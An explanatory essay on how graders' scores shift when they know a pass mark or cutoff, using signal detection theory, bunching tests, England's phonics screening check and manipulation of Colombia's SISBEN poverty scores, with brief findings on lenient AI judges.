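# How graders' scores shift when they know the pass mark

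## What a grader can change once the pass mark is known

A score often matters mainly because someone has set a cutoff. An exam board sets a pass mark, a regulator sets a legal limit, and an AI developer sets a level of capability above which it will not release a model without further safeguards. Graders often know the cutoff, and knowing it can change the score they give the same work. Researchers in several fields have looked for ways to detect this change.

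Suppose a teacher is marking an exam out of 100 with a pass mark of 50, and one script adds up to 49. In one history answer, the candidate names the right cause but explains only half of it. The mark scheme allows two marks for a partial explanation and three for an explanation "with some development". The teacher gave two, though three would be defensible. A teacher who did not know the pass mark would move on to the next script. This teacher knows the candidate is one mark short, so they reread the answer, find some development in it and raise the mark to three. This isn't cheating, but the teacher did not reread the answers of the candidate on 63 or look for a mark to take away from the candidate on 50.

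The teacher is a grader, which here means anyone or anything that turns a performance into a score or verdict. Auditors, inspectors, survey respondents and AI models can all be graders. An AI judge is a language model that scores or classifies the outputs of people or other models. The threshold is the score at which the outcome changes. Some thresholds stay the same for decades, but a rising target is one that somebody raises, or that graders expect somebody to raise, from one round to the next. A grader who knows last year's threshold exactly can therefore still misjudge this year's.

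### Knowing the line and knowing the stakes

The teacher with the script on 49 knew two separate things: where the pass mark was (threshold knowledge) and what would follow from a score above or below it (stakes knowledge). A candidate who fell below it might, for example, lose a university place.

Markers can know the stakes of an exam without knowing its pass mark, and vice versa. Suppose an exam board tells its markers that failing candidates lose their places, but fixes the pass mark only after marking ends. A sympathetic marker cannot tell which scripts need one more mark, and can help only by being a little more generous to everybody. If the markers instead know that the pass mark is 50 but not what the result is used for, they can see which scripts are close but have less reason to change the scores. They will probably still guess that failing is bad for the candidate, so markers who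 know only the pass mark are hard to find outside an experiment.

Knowing the pass mark and knowing the stakes should produce different patterns in the scores. A spike exactly at the pass mark is hard to explain unless somebody knew what it was. A general rise in scores requires only that graders know the stakes, although a grader who knows both may still raise scores generally because that is less conspicuous.

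### Four things a grader can change

The most obvious thing a grader can change is the mark of a borderline item. Food inspections in Los Angeles County are a real counterpart to the script on 49. The inspector starts from 100 and deducts points for violations, but the county publishes only a letter, and an A begins at 90. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) describes a suspicious cluster of scores at 90 that has long been evident. An inspector whose deductions have brought a restaurant to 89 can restore the A by leaving out one minor violation.

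A grader can also change severity, meaning how low they score the same work compared with other graders. Severity varies widely even without a pass mark. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained language models on Polish texts from before 1918, five AI judges read the same 301 machine-written passages under a written definition of prejudice. The most lenient judge found prejudice in 6.3% of them and the most severe in 39.9%. One of the five used a slightly older wording of the definition, but this matters little, because no judge's rate moved by more than 1.7 points when the researchers amended the wording between two runs. When graders differ this much, replacing one with another can look the same as a single grader changing standards. "Grader drift" therefore refers only to a change in one grader's severity, or in the evidence that grader demands, while the work stays the same.

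Graders can also choose which results to re-check. In one-sided re-checking, they re-score only the results on one side of the pass mark, usually the near misses. This raises the pass rate even if graders are no more lenient the second time, because some near misses move up to a pass, while those that move down were already failing.

Finally, a grader may make a sampling shift, which is a change in which items they examine, how many, or when they stop, made because of the threshold. Suppose an auditor may approve a set of accounts if a sample of invoices contains fewer than five errors, and has found four after eighty invoices. The auditor can stop there and approve the accounts, but might find a fifth error by going on to a hundred. A sampling shift is hard to prove because all eighty verdicts can be correct.

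### The criterion, and why an accuracy check can miss it

Severity is a useful concept for marks out of 100, but for verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe" the criterion is more useful. The criterion is the amount of evidence a grader requires before giving a particular verdict. It comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that distinguishes how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer says yes.

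An observer's evidence is noisy, so an unsafe item sometimes looks harmless and a safe one sometimes looks bad. The observer sets a threshold and calls any item whose evidence exceeds it "unsafe". *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the standard measure of discrimination, called sensitivity, as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of unsafe items that the observer catches, F is the share of safe items that the observer wrongly flags, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the distinction between sensitivity and threshold to language models that check recommendations. Such a model may get worse at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones, or it may discriminate as well as before but change how much evidence it requires to reject one.

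A worked example shows how much the second kind of change can matter. Suppose the grader's impression of each item's danger is a number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0 for safe items and 2 for unsafe items. If there are equal numbers of safe and unsafe items and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion for calling an item unsafe is 1.0, halfway between the means. Now suppose the grader learns that every "unsafe" verdict will delay a product, and the criterion rises to 1.3.

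| | Criterion at 1.0 | Criterion at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items missed | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Safe items wrongly flagged | 15.9% | 9.7% |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of each | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy, one item in twenty unsafe | 84.1% | 89.6% |

Sensitivity is 2 in both columns, so the grader is still just as good at telling safe items from unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 items, half of them unsafe, the grader now misses 121 unsafe ones, up from 79, and wrongly flags 48 safe ones, down from 79. Total mistakes rise only from about 159 to about 169. The two bell curves have the same height at the halfway point, so any small move of the criterion from there adds about as many misses as it removes false alarms.

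An accuracy check on 1,000 verdicts would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the fall in accuracy it would need to detect. Counting misses and false alarms separately in the same verdicts would show the drift clearly, because the miss rate has risen by more than eight points. Accuracy is even more misleading when only one item in twenty is unsafe, because the drifting grader's accuracy then goes up, as the last row of the table shows.

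Real validators come close to this pattern. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested AI judges on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences. The judges agreed with the majority of human readers on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five humans did. Yet they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs that should have been flagged, while a single human reader found 47%. Only 5.5% of the pairs should have been flagged, so a judge who approves nearly everything will nearly always agree with people. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), AI validators accepted over 96% of the correct outputs and typically caught fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. Both experiments are evidence that a checker can miss a lopsided criterion, but neither involved a pass mark or a consequence, so they provide no evidence about what makes a criterion move.

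The theory is fairly clear that an observer can adjust the criterion to the payoffs. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* explains monkeys' choices this way, with a larger reward for one answer shifting the criterion so that more trials end in that answer. A grader minimising expected loss would make the example's move from 1.0 to 1.3 after coming to regard a false alarm as about 1.8 times as bad as a miss. So a shift by a grader who knows the stakes may be a sensible response to the consequences of each error rather than a lapse. The dispute is then over whether it was the grader's place to weigh those consequences.

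Whatever moves the criterion may also change sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials on three language models and found that varying their temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are, changed both sensitivity and criterion. Anyone claiming that an AI judge's criterion has moved should therefore report both.

### Detecting a shift

Researchers have three main ways to test whether graders respond to a threshold. The easiest is to look for bunching, which requires only the scores. Scores are bunched when more of them lie just on the passing side of the threshold, and fewer just on the failing side, than a smooth distribution would have. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a statistical test for this. The analyst counts scores in narrow bins, none of which crosses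 the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side, and compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold. McCrary applied the test to the US House of Representatives. Popular elections to the House showed no jump at the winning threshold, as one would expect, since no one can control thousands of ballots to within a few votes. Roll-call votes within the House did show a jump, and there party leaders can count votes beforehand and try to persuade the last few members.

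The House example also raises the main objection to attributing bunching to graders, which is that candidates know the pass mark too, and some aim for it. But students can't control their marks that precisely. A student who wants just 50 might revise enough to expect 55, and then the choice of questions and luck on the day move the result several marks either way. Many students doing this would produce a broad hump around the pass mark rather than a hole at 49 and a spike at 50, because no student can tell during the exam which of those two marks their work will earn. A firm that can read its own meter can keep adjusting until it is just inside a limit, so it may produce a spike there without any influence from the inspector.

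Some spikes have more ordinary causes. Certain totals are more common than their neighbours when marks are deducted several at a time. Many scores of 49 will also disappear from the data if candidates can resit and the records keep only their best result.

Even when bunching clearly comes from graders, the extra mark may have been deserved. A test for bunching also cannot detect a uniform change in severity, because adding two marks to every script shifts the whole distribution and leaves it smooth. And a test that finds no bunching may have missed it. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests on data from 36 published studies that rely on a cut-off. In over 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out a 50% jump in the number of cases at the cut-off.

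Blind re-marking tests the grader's behaviour more directly. A second marker scores the same work without knowing the first score or the outcome that depends on it. If teachers lifted scripts from 49 to 50, some scripts recorded at 50 will get lower marks from the second marker, and the blind marks for recorded 49s and 50s will be closer together than those for recorded 59s and 60s. The comparison with 59s and 60s is needed because marks are noisy, and scripts chosen for their first score tend to move towards the average on a second reading even if nobody was generous. It also guards against a second marker who is more severe than the first. Some judges in *Wieszcz-XIX* were more severe than others by a factor of six.

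Blind re-marking cannot show why the two graders' scores differ. The first grader may have been kind or tired, or may have known the candidate. The method also requires work that survives, so a second reader can mark an essay a year later, but nobody can re-inspect a kitchen as it was last March. It does not help with a sampling shift, because the second marker does not receive the items that the first grader skipped.

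When an authority moves the pass mark, hides it, or changes how scores add up, analysts can compare scores before and after to help determine whether the pass mark affects grading. In 2017, Los Angeles County responded to a cluster of scores at 90 by deducting an additional three points for more than one 4-point violation in the same inspection. A restaurant with two such violations and no others used to score 92 and keep its A, but now scores 89 and loses it. An inspector who wants to spare the restaurant therefore has a new reason to record the second violation as a less serious one.

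If double violations then became rarer, though, the cause could be restaurant owners cleaning up, since they had the same incentive to avoid them. A before-and-after comparison shows that somebody responded to the rule. To identify who, the analyst needs something the rule could not have improved, such as a blind second score or a group of inspections exempt from the rule. Anything else that changed that year could also explain the drop. It is also hard to separate the effect of knowing the pass mark from the effect of knowing what happens to those below it, because reforms often change both together.

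### Drift that needs no threshold

Graders' scoring also drifts when there is no pass mark to consider. An analyst who doesn't allow for this drift can mistake it for a response to the pass mark, or miss a real response that the drift hides. There is usually no reason to expect drift to be concentrated at the pass mark, which helps somewhat in distinguishing the two.

The order of marking alone can change a score. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied a large American university that uses Canvas, an online system that sorts students' work by surname by default. Work graded later got lower scores and ruder comments. It also drew more requests for a regrade, which suggests that the marking got worse, not just stricter. According to ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment*,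 the first ten pieces usually scored about 3.5 points out of 100 higher than the fiftieth to sixtieth. That is several times the single mark at issue in the script on 49. When a small group of graders worked in reverse alphabetical order, students with surnames early in the alphabet got the lower scores, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain the gap.

Inspectors become more lenient as they tire, so fatigue does not always make assessors harsher. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cite fewer violations after more hours of inspecting, and fewer when a visit threatens to run past the end of their usual day. They also cite more after visiting a place with worse compliance. Inspectors probably differ from graders because finding a violation takes effort, whereas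 a tired teacher can take marks off an essay without reading it closely. Whatever the reason, the direction of the drift depends on the job, and an analyst cannot assume it in advance.

Criteria may also change because graders are still working out what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Parreira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs, thumbs up or thumbs down, while building automatic checks for them. Two of the practitioners had a rule that the names the model extracted from a text must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one exception. After seeing how common exceptions were, both wanted to pass outputs in which most of the names qualified. One of the two twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call such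 changes in criteria "criteria drift", and they doubt that more time would prevent it, since graders adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. One short exercise with nine people cannot settle that. Some of the change was surely improvement, since graders can learn partway through that a rule was too strict, but they have then judged early and late items by different rules.

The frequency of violations also has its own effect on judgment. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier judged not blue. The shift persisted when the experimenters warned them of the decline, told them to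 be consistent, or offered ten dollars to the five most consistent people. When blue dots became more common, judgments moved in the opposite direction. The effect also appeared with threatening faces, and with research proposals that participants judged as if they sat on an ethics board. The groups were small, with 21 people in the first study, but the result held across seven studies. Levari and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity and criterion in the usual way, because "is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer for counting hits and false alarms.

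If a new rule makes violations rarer, inspectors may start to count milder things as violations. A before-and-after comparison of the recorded totals would then understate the improvement.

Whether they do so seems to depend on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. In one condition, they told participants after every answer whether it was right. Without feedback, the category widened, as before. With feedback, it narrowed, and people began to miss real blue dots, just as people searching simulated airport X-rays miss weapons when weapons are rare. Lyu and colleagues defined the right answer by dividing the colour range at its midpoint, which let them compute both sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion moved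 in opposite directions with and without feedback. They explain that people without feedback notice how seldom they say yes and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms.

The human pattern may not hold for AI judges. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) trained a neural network with a single recurrent unit on a similar sequence, in which one category became rare halfway through. When they tested it on a series where that category was scarce, the network recognised only 61% of the rare items but almost all of the common ones, the reverse of what Levari's students did. The network is far simpler than a modern language model, so the result does not show which way an AI judge would drift, or whether it would drift at all.

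## England's phonics check, where the pass mark was announced and then withheld

Every June, six-year-olds in England's state schools read 40 words aloud to a teacher they know. Half are real words, such as "jump" and "portrait". The other half are invented, such as "yune" and "groiks", and each appears beside a picture of an imaginary creature so that children do not try to read it as a word they know. The government introduced this phonics screening check in 2012 to find children who cannot yet turn letters into sounds as well as expected for their age. The teacher decides on the spot whether each word is right, giving a score out of 40. Children who score below the pass mark should get extra help from the school, and they take the check again a year later.

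The pass mark was 32 in every check from 2012 to 2025. Teachers knew it beforehand in 2012 and 2013, and it appears at the start of the *2013 phonics screening check scoring guidance* (2013), which they used for marking. The government wanted schools to start helping immediately when children fell short, according to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2013). Since 2014 the Department has released the mark only after the check. The extra help and the repeat check stayed the same, so the change removed teachers' knowledge of the threshold, or at least their certainty about it, but not their knowledge of the stakes.

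### The scores around 32

Townley and Gotts (2013) reported for the Department in *Topic Note* that 7% of children scored exactly 32 in 2012 and just under 2% scored 31. About 580,000 children took the check, so roughly 40,000 scored 32 and fewer than 12,000 scored 31. The number of children on each mark climbed until the high twenties, started to fall at 28, jumped at 32, then dropped back and began to climb again at 35.

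The pilot a year earlier had no such jump. In June 2011, 12,786 children took one of 18 trial versions, before anyone had set a pass mark. The Department's *Phonics screening check 2012 technical report* attributes the difference to the pass mark printed in the 2012 guidance. The pilot was large enough to reveal a spike, since the peak at 32 is plain in the report's slightly smaller sample of 12,190 children from the 2012 check. Schools had longer to prepare in 2012, and 58% of children reached the standard, against 30% in the pilot. But more preparation should raise scores generally, and it is hard to see why it would concentrate them at 32. A quirk of the 2012 word list is also an unlikely explanation, since the 2013 check used different words and had a spike at the same mark.

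Townley and Gotts estimated in two ways how many children would have passed without the spike. In the first, they deleted the counts for scores from 26 to 35 and drew a smooth curve across the gap. This gave a pass rate of 54%, four points below the actual rate, a difference of about 23,000 children. In the second, they used the characteristics of children well away from the pass mark to predict the results of those near it, which gave 46%. They consider the second method more robust, but it is a poor guide to the size of the spike because it counts a child as passing only if the predicted chance of passing is above 50%. If a hundred borderline children each have a 40% chance, about forty should pass, but this method counts none of them as passing.

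The estimate of four percentage points also suggests that some teachers gave a child more than one extra mark. If four of the seven points at 32 are excess, about 3% of children would ordinarily get each score in that region. The shortfall at 31 is then only a little over one point, so the rest of the excess must have come from children who would otherwise have scored 30 or below. That would fit the dip that begins at 28.

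| Check | Pass mark while teachers were marking | Children reaching the standard | Scores around the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 pilot | None set | 30% | No spike |
| 2012 | 32, announced | 58% | 7% on 32, just under 2% on 31 |
| 2013 | 32, announced | 69% | Spike at 32 |
| 2014 | 32, withheld | 74% | No spike, according to the Department |
| 2016 | 32, withheld | 81% | Steep rise at 32, milder than in 2012 and 2013 |

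The Department for Education's 2014 edition of the same statistics says that the spike of the two earlier years "is not seen in 2014". It includes a chart to support this but gives no percentages for 31 or 32 in the text. Two years later, Whittaker reported a steep rise around 32 in *Phonics check needs rethink after data shows ‘something dodgy’*, though it was less severe than when teachers knew the pass mark.

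The nearest thing to a figure for the later years comes from *A new ‘check’ isn’t the way to change teachers’ minds*, a column by the headteacher Michael Tidd in the teachers' magazine Tes. After the pass mark had been 32 for five years, he calculated that lowering it to 31 would have added less than 1% to the pass rate, and that raising it to 33 would have taken off more than 3%. So fewer than 1% of children scored 31 and more than 3% scored 32. The peak at 32 had roughly halved since 2012, but over three times as many children still scored 32 as 31, which is close to the 2012 ratio. These are one headteacher's rounded sums, but they suggest that the Department and its critics could both be right. A spike at 32 means that 32 is more common than both 31 and 33. If 33 is about as common as 32, there is no spike, but there can still be a sharp rise from 31 to 32. Teachers who only suspect that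 the pass mark is 32 might well produce this pattern, because some would take a child to 33 to be safe.

Some of the shrinkage would have happened anyway, because fewer children were near the pass mark once most were passing comfortably. By 2024, according to FFT Education Datalab, a tenth of the year group scored between 14 and 31, an average of about 0.6% on each mark, so teachers had few children to lift over the pass mark. The fall from 7% to a little over 3% is therefore larger than the effect of hiding the mark.

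### Better teaching, borderline children and generous hearing

Better teaching explains much of the rise in the pass rate but very little of the spike at 32. The share of children with full marks rose from 9% in 2012 to 11% in 2013, even though teachers, who knew the pass mark, gained nothing by raising a 39 to a 40. But no kind of teaching makes 31 a rare score and 32 a common one. Even schools that drilled their borderline children could not have targeted a score of exactly 32, because the check's standard error is 2.1 marks.

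Many children were close to the standard in 2012, but that also doesn't explain why more scored 32 than 31, because it should have made both scores about equally common.

The pass rate still rose by five points in 2014, when the mark was withheld, and the number of schools where at least 95% of children passed rose from 276 to 611, according to *Phonics additional statistics*. Both increases could be due to better teaching, or to teachers giving every child the benefit of the doubt because they no longer knew the mark. That leniency would have raised scores without leaving a spike at the pass mark.

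The spike must have come mostly from the marking. Teachers could have heard doubtful answers generously during the check, which requires no dishonesty, or altered scores afterwards. Answers can be hard to judge because invented words have no established pronunciation and some groups of letters can stand for several sounds. Suppose a child reads "groiks", an invented word that fewer than half of the children in the 2012 sample got right, and the teacher can barely make out the final "s". A teacher who has kept count and knows the child needs one more mark will probably hear the "s". Townley and Gotts suggest that teachers gave borderline children the benefit of the doubt "consciously or unconsciously", and in a case like this the teacher might not know which.

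Altering a finished score is more serious. Local authorities visit at least a tenth of their schools around the time of the check, and the government can annul results after an investigation. The 2014 timetable also suggests that alteration was not the main cause of the spike. According to Tes, schools were to give the check in the week of 16 June and learn the pass mark on 30 June. The Standards and Testing Agency's *2025 phonics screening check assessment and reporting arrangements* (2024) gave schools until 18 July to send in their results, nearly four weeks after the mark came out. If schools had similar time in 2014, they could still have changed a 31 to a 32 after learning the pass mark, yet the spike disappeared. This is not conclusive, because changing a sheet two weeks later may feel much worse than changing it on the day.

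Blind re-marking can't show whether teachers heard answers generously or altered scores afterwards unless the children's answers were recorded. The marks for individual words, which the Department collected for its 2012 sample, might help. Harder words tend to come later in the check, when a teacher who is keeping count knows how many more the child needs to pass. If generous hearing produced the spike at 32, children with that score should have more of the last words marked correct than their earlier answers would predict. Scores altered afterwards need not follow that pattern.

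### How the government and the unions read the spike

In their technical report, the Department's analysts first described the peak as consistent with teachers allowing for the check's imprecision and using their own judgement of whether a child had reached the standard. This is partly reasonable, because a child who scores 31 one day might score 33 the next. But the reverse could equally happen, so teachers correcting for imprecision in both directions would also have moved some children down, and more children would have been recorded with a score of 31.

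After the second spike, in 2013, the Department for Education decided to withhold the pass mark. A spokesman told Tes that the government would not use the check to judge schools and expected teachers to "take professional responsibility for the accurate marking of the test". The methodology notes to the Department's *Phonics screening check attainment* now say that the mark is withheld so that it cannot influence teachers as they judge each word.

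The unions blamed the test and how it was used. In 2016 Anne Heavey of the Association of Teachers and Lecturers told Schools Week that "something dodgy" was going on and that the assessments needed an urgent rethink. Russell Hobby, who led the National Association of Head Teachers, argued that any test loses its diagnostic value once it is used for accountability, as he thought this one increasingly was. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, thought that teachers dislike sorting children into passes and fails, either because the label might harm the child or because someone might judge the teacher by the results. Both Hobby and Bishop were describing the stakes attached to the test, which the Department did not remove when it withheld the pass mark.

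A generous mark may not have helped the child. The check exists to direct extra help to children who score below the pass mark, and a child whose teacher raised their score from 30 to 32 no longer had a formal claim to that help. The teacher could still provide it, and may have thought the child would do better with the help but without being labelled as having failed.

### A secret that teachers could guess

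Withholding a pass mark hides it only if teachers cannot work it out. In June 2014 a teacher had seen a pass mark of 32 twice and might have wondered whether the government would change it. By June 2025 the mark had been 32 in all eleven previous checks. If teachers were acting on a guess, the cliff at 32 should have gradually returned as the guess became more reliable. The reports fit this, going from no spike in 2014 to a steep rise in 2016 and what Tidd calls "a marked peak at just the right place". But they are weak evidence of a trend, because the Department was looking for a spike while the others were looking at a cliff.

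Tidd mentions a cynical explanation, that the government kept the pass mark at 32 because raising it would have made the pass rate fall instead of rise. He thinks it more likely that the mark stayed the same because the check is simple enough to keep equally difficult from year to year. Either way, teachers could guess the mark.

Before the 2026 check, a Tes guide told schools that the pass mark had been 32 in recent years and was "not likely to change". On 22 June, after the check, the government announced a pass mark of 31 in *Phonics screening check* (2026). The words differ every year, and the government lowers the mark when they are harder. It is unclear whether they were noticeably harder in 2026. A literacy adviser at HFL Education (2026) counted 32 words in the paper that need only what children learn in their first year of school, but declined to say whether the check was harder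 than before. The pass rate rose from 80% to 82%, according to the Department for Education. Judging by Tidd's figures, lowering the pass mark by one would alone have added less than a percentage point.

For the first time, the pass mark teachers expected differed from the real one, so the scores could show which one they had marked to. The Department for Education's methodology notes give the mean score for 2026 (34) and the median (37), but show the rest of the distribution only as a line on a chart. The Department's *Phonics screening check mark distribution*, a file with the number of children on every mark, covers 2022 to 2025.

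An excess of scores at 32, with too few at 30 and 31, would mean that teachers had marked children up to the pass mark they expected. A child on 31 gained nothing in 2026 by moving up to 32, so the pattern would be hard to explain in any other way. It would also mean that withholding the pass mark in earlier years had kept little from teachers.

If the excess of scores is at 31 and the gap is at 30, that would suggest schools changed scores after 22 June, because hardly anyone can have expected a pass mark of 31 while the children were reading. The remedy would then be to collect the scores before releasing the pass mark.

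The 2025 counts would make it easier to interpret 2026 counts that run smoothly through both marks. If the 2025 counts are smooth too, teachers have probably stopped letting the pass mark influence their scoring. But if the 2025 counts jump sharply at 32 and the 2026 counts don't jump at either mark, neither guessing the pass mark nor changing scores later explains the 2025 jump very well, and it would be worth checking whether the earlier word lists contributed to it.

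## Colombia's poverty score, whose formula was released to local officials

Some scores come from a formula too complicated to work out on a doorstep, so a grader can know the cut-off without knowing which answers would put a case on the right side of it. Local officials in Colombia were in roughly that position until 1997, when the central government showed them the formula behind its poverty score. A teacher giving England's phonics check can keep a running total, because every correct word adds one mark. England's government later did the opposite of Colombia's, withholding a pass mark that teachers had known.

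Colombia began scoring households in 1994 under SISBEN, short for "system of beneficiary selection" in Spanish. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and people elsewhere could ask for an interview. A computer program turned the answers to about two dozen questions into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. In towns and cities, a family that scored 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, a wider range of help such as food for the elderly. Because families qualified by scoring low, bunching would put too many of them just below the cutoff.

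The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the computer program, but each municipality decided when to interview and processed the answers itself. The graders were the interviewers, the clerks who typed in the answers and the officials above them.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that some local politicians first timed the interviews to suit elections. Then, when officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the scores at 47. Their 2010 working paper version covers about 18 million people in the poorer urban neighbourhoods of 785 municipalities, interviewed from 1994 to 2003.

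### Knowing the cut-off and knowing the formula

The formula adds up points for each answer, and Camacho and Conover list all the point values in a web appendix. Suppose a family of five has three rooms in a brick house with a cement floor, a tiled roof without a ceiling, piped water, rubbish collection and a toilet connected to the sewer. Each parent has four or five years of schooling and is self-employed without social security. The family's income per head is 30% of the minimum wage, and they own four basic appliances but no washing machine. Their score is 47.73, slightly too high for the insurance.

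| Change to the recorded answers | Score | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.73 | No |
| One parent out of work, income unchanged | 47.06 | No |
| Three basic appliances instead of four | 46.80 | Yes |
| Income per head at 25% of the minimum wage | 46.39 | Yes |
| A latrine instead of a toilet connected to the sewer | 43.35 | Yes |

An official who knows only the cut-off knows that this family must look poorer, but has to guess how much poorer. Removing one appliance from the family's record is enough, even though recording a parent as unemployed, which sounds like a bigger change, is not. An official with the formula can pick the smallest change that works, or one that nobody can check by looking at the house, such as a lower income.

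Municipalities ran the scoring program themselves, so even while the formula was secret, a patient clerk could presumably have entered different sets of answers until the score fell to 47. Once local officials had the formula, they no longer needed this trial and error.

### Interviews before elections

Even officials who had difficulty aiming for a particular score could choose when to conduct interviews. Camacho and Conover counted monthly interviews, allowing for differences between municipalities and neighbourhoods. They found spikes around mayoral elections between 1994 and 1997, most noticeably before the 1997 vote. The earlier evidence is less convincing because one of the peaks they attribute to elections falls in 1995, when Colombia held no mayoral election.

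An interview could win a vote because many people thought it was enough to qualify them. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another post later. Camacho and Conover call the timing strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since families needed an interview before they could receive anything.

This resembles a sampling shift, but the cutoff at 47 was not the reason for it. A family scoring 60 would have been just as grateful as a family scoring 40 if it believed an interview was enough to qualify.

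There were no obvious spikes in interviewing after 1998. Some politicians may still have been offering interviews for votes, though, as a newspaper alleged in an October 2000 headline.

### The break at 47

Local officials received the formula some time after July 1997, in a training presentation that the National Planning Department also issued as a pamphlet. For each year, Camacho and Conover estimated how sharply the number of people drops as scores pass 47.

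| Year | Estimated break at 47 | Mayoral election |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 1995 | 0.08 | |
| 1996 | 0.08 | |
| 1997 (formula released after July) | 0.02 | Yes |
| 1998 | 0.87 | |
| 1999 | 1.21 | |
| 2000 | 1.42 | Yes |
| 2001 | 1.68 | |
| 2002 | 1.57 | |
| 2003 | 1.55 | Yes |

The first four estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other six are significant at the 1% level. The estimates appear to be in percentage points of people per point of score, as in the accompanying charts. If so, the share of people on each score fell by about 1.7 percentage points at the line in 2001. That is a large drop, because an even spread over the scale would put only about 1% of people on each score.

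Camacho and Conover counted how many of the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score. The counts change smoothly through 47, so the formula does not produce the break by itself.

A recession in 1999 might have made more families poor, but that should also have affected other data. Camacho and Conover applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained anything from a low score, and found no break at 47 in any of them. This is close to re-marking the urban poor blind as a group, though not the same families. The 1993 survey is an especially good comparison because its questions were almost identical to SISBEN's.

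If municipalities had got better at finding poor neighbourhoods, scores would have shifted generally, without a break at 47, just as they would have with better teaching in England. Camacho and Conover also found that the ratio of interviews in poorer neighbourhoods to those in richer ones stayed fairly steady.

### Copied answers and impossible scores

Most of the manipulation was in the recorded answers. Camacho and Conover recalculated every score from those answers, and the results usually matched the scores on file. The distribution of recalculated scores also drops abruptly at 47, so most municipalities cannot have simply replaced the true score with a lower one.

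A few municipalities used cruder methods. Four in one region recorded whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce, all below the cut-off. Eight municipalities accounted for most of the cases in which every component of the score was zero, which is very unlikely for a real family.

Camacho and Conover looked for copied answers by finding families whose scores on all four parts of the index (education, housing, demographics and utilities) exactly matched another family's in the same municipality and month. They flagged the places and months where such matches were most common. This picked out about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below 47, compared with half of the respondents in the 1993 survey. Officials had interviewed 91% of the flagged people after 1997, though those years make up only about three-fifths of the period, so copying seems to have become more common.

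One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records all showed a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Households could hardly have produced such identical records by copying their neighbours, and a supervisor would have noticed them.

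With a score of 31, these 45,000 people are so far below the cut-off that they add nothing to the break at 47, so a bunching test would miss them. Whoever entered the records did not strictly need the formula, because they could have copied the answers of one real family that scored 31. The formula is more useful to an official who wants each record to look like the household it describes.

Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, about a third of the number who should have been eligible. The flagged records cover at most a seventh of those people, so it is less certain who changed the rest. Families also lied, reportedly hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. Such lies would generally lower scores, but a family would need to know the formula to get a score just under 47. An interviewer who had learned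 the formula could have helped families do this without instruction from the mayor.

### Closer elections, larger breaks

If politicians were behind the altered scores, the break should be larger where a few extra votes matter more. Camacho and Conover measured competition by the gap between the winner's and runner-up's vote shares at the previous election. They compared this gap with the break in the six months before the next election, allowing for fixed differences between municipalities. When the earlier race was one standard deviation closer (about 18 percentage points), the break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. This is a modest effect, around 15% of the average break.

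Competition had no significant effect on the break in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. This supports the political explanation only weakly, because the main result rests on just 132 observations and the estimate for a year earlier, 0.07, is so imprecise that it may not differ from the main one.

Municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers had smaller breaks, which would make sense if officials there were more afraid of exposure. But the differences in Camacho and Conover's published appendix are only 0.03 to 0.07 of a standard deviation, and these municipalities differ from the others in many other ways.

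### What else changed around 1997

The release of the formula can explain why the break appeared in 1998, because it let officials work out for themselves what score a set of answers would produce. Officials had reasons to enrol voters throughout, and the cut-off stayed at 47, so neither can explain the timing.

Camacho and Conover model a politician who can win votes by holding interviews before an election or by lowering scores. If F is the share of people whose true scores are at or below the cut-off, the politician does best by lowering the scores of a fraction k(1 − F)/c of the people above it and holding a fraction kF/h of all interviews before the election. Here c is the cost of altering scores, h is the cost of holding interviews early, and k rises with the value of office, the closeness of the race and the value voters place on the benefit. Releasing the formula reduced c, so politicians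 should alter more scores.

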